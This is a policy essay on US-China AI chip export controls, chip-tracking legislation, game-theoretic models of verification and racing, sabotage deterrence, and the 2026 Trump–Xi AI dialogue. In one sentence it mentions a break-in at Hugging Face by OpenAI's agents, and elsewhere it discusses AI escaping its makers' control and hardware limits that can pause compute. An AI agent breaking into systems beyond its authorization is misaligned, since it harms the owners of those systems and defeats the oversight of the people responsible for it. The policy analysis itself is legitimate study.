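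On 8 December 2026 the bill became part of the House's final text of the annual defence bill, so Congress is adding monitoring to denial rather than replacing it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress is on track to pass the package within days. The package includes the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

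Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips that companies export or move abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, but it would not have to be electronic. On-site audits, location checks by landmark, and regular certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips would all count. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

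If the law took effect at the end of 2026, the basic requirement would start by the end of 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Rehman points out that the 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic requirement instead of a year.

Lawmakers also loosened the bill's reporting requirement. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, obliges Commerce to make companies report when a chip fails its check. The June version says only that the rule "may" include this duty. Commerce may also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. Without the duty to report, an exporter could learn that a large customer's chips had stopped responding and not report it. The delays in the Megaspeed case suggest that this risk is at least as serious as technical failure.

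The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would directly cost the federal government only $12 million from 2026 to 2031, about the price of 30 eight-chip servers. Assuming for illustration that checks had stopped four-fifths of the smuggling through 2025, the formula for leakage implies that China's delay would have been about one and a half months longer if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, or almost three months longer if it grew fourfold. Chip companies and data centres would bear further costs, but these would have to reach billions of dollars before checks cost as much per month of delay as refusing full-scale H200 sales would have.

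### Nvidia's position and China's objections

Nvidia has built part of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres and could show which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this".

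Foster has nothing in writing to support his account, and he wants the bill to pass. But what he says is consistent with how the technology works, since the timing check needs only software on chips like the H100. Three companies backing the bill also develop location technology and have acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), relaying NBC.

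China objects to the American controls and to tracking features in the chips it imports. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing calls in Congress for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer argued publicly against adding kill switches. A year later Beijing condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

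The complaint about back doors helped Beijing steer buyers towards Chinese chips, but the concern may still be sincere. No government wants its hospitals and banks to run on machines that a rival can switch off. The American government has a similar concern about cars. The defence bill would ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, and an earlier American rule against them cited the risk that drivers' data would reach China.

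### Privacy and security holes

The loss of privacy depends on the monitoring method. A location check reveals little more than a distance. Records of how a customer uses rented chips could expose a new product or a research plan. Sending European customers' records to American officials may also conflict with European privacy law. Governments could also use a register of chips to decide which companies or critics are allowed computing power.

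Security is a greater worry with off-switches, because anyone who stole the means of issuing licences could stop thousands of data centres. In 1993 the US government introduced a comparable technology, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the key. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption while blocking officials' access. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

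The June version of the Chip Security Act mostly avoids this danger because it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, features that disable a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to chips. But it does not clearly forbid Commerce from asking for them later, and foreign buyers will notice.

### Unmonitored suppliers and chips already sold

Buyers who dislike monitoring may look for another supplier. In the late 1980s India asked to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States blocked the sale of the model India wanted and approved a weaker one, with restrictions on its use. India founded its own supercomputing centre in 1988, and by 1991 the centre had built a machine with British-designed processors. The refusal probably did more to prompt this than the restrictions did. India could respond so quickly because it could buy good processors elsewhere.

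A Malaysian data centre has no such choice today because Huawei cannot meet demand in China, but that will change if Chinese production grows. The June version allows for this by making Commerce assess foreign competitors every year and letting it waive the requirements if they burden American companies too heavily. Buyers will also accept monitoring more readily if they get something in return. A Thai operator that now waits for a licence might welcome a location check that let it buy chips without a licence. The bill asks Commerce to recommend such exchanges but does not guarantee them.

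Chips already sold are a temporary problem. The bill would not cover a chip already installed abroad unless its owner moved it again, and it could not reach chips already smuggled into China. But if the world's stock of AI computing power keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips sold before the end of 2027 will provide a third of the total one year later and a ninth after two years.

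## Limits that rival states agree on or enforce by threat

An agreement could slow both rivals, whereas export controls slow only the target state. This matters if the leader also wants more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that American companies need more time to make their models safe. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit how either country trains or sells civilian models.

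### Why both sides may race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back their most advanced AI or race ahead with it. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, with both set to zero when both states hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −15, 10 |
| A races | 10, −15 | −5, −5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gains 10 by racing and nothing by holding back. If B races, A loses 5 by racing and 15 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and each loses 5, although both would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A slowdown by one side alone fails for the same reason, since A's loss would grow from 5 to 15. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains this problem to readers who want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as jobs, and cites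 a poll from early October in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about these payoffs. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that states are giving up safety rules for leads that vanish within months, which would make the 10 much too high. His main figure, a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent, is weak because percentages are a poor guide to how long catching up takes. But the measured lag of four to eight months supports his general point in fields where such a lead is worth little.

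Racing alone could even be harmful if a hurriedly built system might escape its makers' control. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 10 to −2, neither state wants to race if it is sure the other will hold back. That problem is easier to solve, but with these numbers A should still hold back only if it thinks B is more than five-sixths likely to do the same, because being left behind is so much worse than racing together.

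Verification gives each state the confidence to hold back when racing alone is harmful, and it also lets each state punish the other for cheating when racing alone is advantageous.

### How likely detection has to be, and how fast

Suppose that both states have promised to hold back, and A is thinking of training a forbidden model in secret. If B never finds out, A gains 10. If B finds out, A loses 20, of which 5 is the cost of a renewed race and 15 comes from penalties such as tariffs and lost chip supplies. If *p* is the chance of detection, A can expect

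10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

from cheating. This is negative once *p* is above one third, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation. The penalties matter a great deal, though. If B could do nothing except start racing again, detection would cost A only 5, and the chance of detection would have to be above two thirds.

This assumes that B finds out before A has gained anything. If B finds out halfway through, A keeps 5 of the 10, and the chance of detection needed to deter A rises from 33 to 40 per cent. If B finds out only when the model is finished, the chance needed rises to 50 per cent. Penalties may also be less effective by then. A can copy and hide a finished model, which is a file, and may not care much about tariffs if the model is already helping to build a better one. Once the penalties are smaller than A's gain, even certain detection does not deter it.

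Inspectors are also more likely to catch a longer violation. If they have a 10 per cent chance of spotting a secret training run in any given month, they will catch 27 per cent of three-month runs and 34 per cent of four-month runs. Cheating is therefore worth the risk for the shorter run but not for the longer one. A state with more chips can finish sooner, but it has a larger site to hide.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, already bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could build a weapon from diverted material. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into a weapon in weeks. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year.

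### What an agreement could limit

| Design | What it limits | Who verifies | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip agreement on the nuclear model | Chip imports by states that don't regulate frontier AI | An international agency | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| Global regime with a means to pause | Training above a ceiling, and possibly chip production | Auditors, using chip registers and usage records | Chips stop working; governments seize them or fine the owner |
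| Cap between two states | The size of the largest training runs | Each other's agencies or joint inspectors | The other state drops the cap and can add penalties |
| Incident channel | Nothing | Nobody | No fixed penalty |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for chips. Each state would regulate its own developers, starting by requiring advance notice of any training run above about 10^26 operations. An International AI Agency would certify the national rules and check that states followed them. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

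AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because the chip industry is more concentrated. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A state that quit the agreement would also be left with chips that soon fell behind, whereas nuclear material keeps its value much longer. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea for breaking its obligations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

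But the penalty works only on states that import chips. The United States designs most of them. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in principle cut off American companies, but it is hard to imagine either doing so. China would have less to lose each year as its own factories improved. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so they may come too late if research is fully automated around 2028.

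Al Ramiah and colleagues want a system that could stop dangerous training anywhere in the world. They compare it to taxation, which has rules that define what people owe, tax deducted from wages before anyone can evade it, and audits afterwards. Limits in the chips would be the equivalent of wage deductions, because they would prevent the chips from being used in a training run above the ceiling.

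Regulatory proposals often set thresholds of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, a little more than Huawei's Horinger data centre. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, such a cluster would reach 10^25 operations in less than three days. Inspectors who arrived a month later would be too late, so sites this large need either limits built into the hardware or inspectors permanently on site. Hardware that can enforce such limits is years away. Whoever controlled its ability to pause computation could also stop the data centres that hospitals and companies in every other country depend on, so deciding who should control it is at least as hard as the engineering.

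Two states could start more simply by capping their own largest training runs. A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved, so Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^24 after two years. Inspectors would have to find smaller sites as the cap fell. About 400 H100s, drawing only about half a megawatt, could perform 1.25 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

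A common cap would also end the leader's advantage, because American companies would stop at the cap and Chinese companies would reach it some months later. Washington would accept that only if it feared the technology more than it valued being ahead. A cap that both sides raised together at an agreed pace could preserve the lead, but the follower might refuse it for that reason.

An incident channel is the least demanding design, since it limits nothing. It can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the government that had the accident decides to report it. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report a nuclear accident if its fallout could affect another country.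 Other countries might not detect a runaway AI system until it attacked something within their borders.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also try to enforce a limit that its rival never accepted. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that if one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and finally attack the power supply or the data centre. A state that foresaw this would not try. They think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable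 by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what a company is training there. A breakthrough in algorithms would leave no outward sign. Spies inside the companies might notice one, but a government could not count on having them in the right place.

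Rivals also have to recognise the danger in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the three had drawn their line too late, at the point where AI begins to improve itself without people. By then a rival might have very little time to act. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to observe, but ordinary civilian projects would exceed it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made the related objection that year that a saboteur has to strike first on uncertain evidence, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months in 2026, and no day in that period stood out as the time for a rival to attack.

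The risk of war weakens the threat further. Suppose, on the scale of the earlier table, that sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of saving B from a loss of 15, but could start a war in which B would lose 300. The average gain is 9, so sabotage makes sense only if the chance of war is below 3 per cent. Bombing a data centre on another great power's territory would surely carry a higher risk than that. Corrupting a training run might be safe enough, but it would achieve less, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one of them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme.

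Even successful sabotage would hurt civilians, because the data centres that train frontier models also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary companies. The leading country's data centres would be the most likely targets, so a policy that widens the American lead also gives China more reason to attack them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility that China would act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. An attack on Taiwan would threaten the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

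Deterrence by sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement. Governments may behave this way in a crisis, but nobody could rely on it to control how fast civilian AI develops.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At a three-day summit in Washington in September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which some commentators compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. It is not obvious that Washington would have had to report even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer.

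CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that there were no major breakthroughs, but it quotes analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more ambitious plans for the dialogue, telling an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

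Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

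The two reports are compatible if the guardrails are narrow. Bessent said afterwards that the commitment was for people always to take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This does not restrict civilian AI, so a government can keep the commitment and still compete for a lead in AI. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

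Each president's position suits his country's place in the AI race. The leader gives up more than the follower under common rules, so Xi gives up little by supporting them until somebody asks China to admit inspectors to its data centres. The United States hasn't asked, and because Trump rejects global rules, nobody has found out what limits China would accept.

### Slowing down at home

In the United States, the pressure to slow down comes largely from the AI industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but that the letter did not specify how to do so.

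In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent research from becoming fully automated.

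The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days in law, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company has also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Unlike a compute cap, a waiting period does not become looser as algorithms improve. But to check compliance, inspectors would have to see how a company's researchers use its models, not just count chips, so an international version would need foreign evaluators inside companies such as DeepSeek and Anthropic.

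Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. If each American laboratory builds two major new models a year, and the legal wait delays each successor by its full length, the laboratories would lose four to six months a year. With a lead of four to eight months, China would catch up in eight months to two years.

The real loss would be smaller, because researchers would keep working during the wait. Chinese laboratories would also slow down to the extent that they learn from American models. Still, the example shows why Amodei wants to hold China back at the same time. Rhodium Group treats this as the central argument for the strictest controls: if full research automation is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too.

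Denial could make up for some of the delay. Rhodium Group's strict policy would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, which would add 3.3 to 6 months to China's lag according to the lag formula. In this example, that would make up for between seven and eighteen months of legal waits. Denial could make up for more only if it kept slowing the growth of China's computing power, which it might do until Chinese factories catch up. After that, American laboratories could keep waiting without losing their lead only if Chinese laboratories waited too, which would require an agreement.

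### Whether denial helps or prevents a deal

Supporters of denial think it makes an agreement more likely. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in compute. A rival has little reason to accept limits if it expects to overtake the leader, but may prefer a deal if it expects to fall further behind. The leader can also take its time negotiating. If this argument is right, Chinese offers should improve as controls tighten and disappear if Chinese laboratories get enough chips to catch up.

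Critics reply that a country won't negotiate in good faith with a rival that is trying to hold it back. Amodei wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that this contradicts Amodei's call for cooperation (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how US policy shifted from an early concern with misuse of AI in general to an effort to slow China in particular. Beijing may therefore read every safety proposal as another attempt to deny it the technology.

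If this second argument is right, China will respond to tighter controls by leaving talks, refusing inspections and spending more on its own chips. There is some evidence that hostile language also harms cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in Singapore's The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against common threats. But the study examined the public, not the leaders who decide whether to cooperate.

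The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 was a small test of whether denial prevents cooperation. The United States announced its rule on remote access three days before the summit, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Xi still attended and agreed to the guardrails, and Beijing did not immediately retaliate with its mineral controls. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that denial makes any cooperation impossible. It does little to support the supporters' case, because after four years of controls China has not agreed to any limit on how it trains models. Both states risk little by talking, but an agreement to let inspectors into data centres would require far more trust, and nobody has tested whether denial prevents such an agreement.

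Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to get limits that bind both countries. The United States would then give up denial in exchange for an agreement. Amodei, however, wants to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", which leaves Washington much less to offer.

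That matters after a deal as well as before it, as the detection example shows. Suppose that lost chip supplies account for 10 of the 15 points in penalties. If China already can't buy or rent the chips, Washington can't threaten to cut them off. Being caught cheating then leaves China 10 points worse off instead of 20, and inspectors need a 50 per cent chance of catching it instead of 33 per cent. Rhodium Group's plan to let China rent chips through American cloud companies would restore the penalty, because Washington could suspend the accounts as soon as it found a violation. But China would have to believe that it would keep its access as long as it complied, and sudden changes in American policy on the H20 have made that hard to believe.

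A rival may accept second place for a time if it gets something in return. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five the United States and Britain each had. In exchange, the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. The battleship limits held for more than a decade, although all three navies moved much of their competition to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japanese officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A similar ratio for AI compute might last for some years, and even three or four years would cover the period in which OpenAI and others expect to automate research. But five to three is a much smaller advantage than the seven to one the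 United States has now.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, while Congress is close to passing its new chip restrictions. If denial prevents cooperation, Beijing will probably suspend the dialogue or leave the incident channel unused once the restrictions become law. If denial instead makes China more willing to negotiate, Beijing will probably begin to offer concessions it has so far withheld, starting with outside access to its laboratories or data centres.
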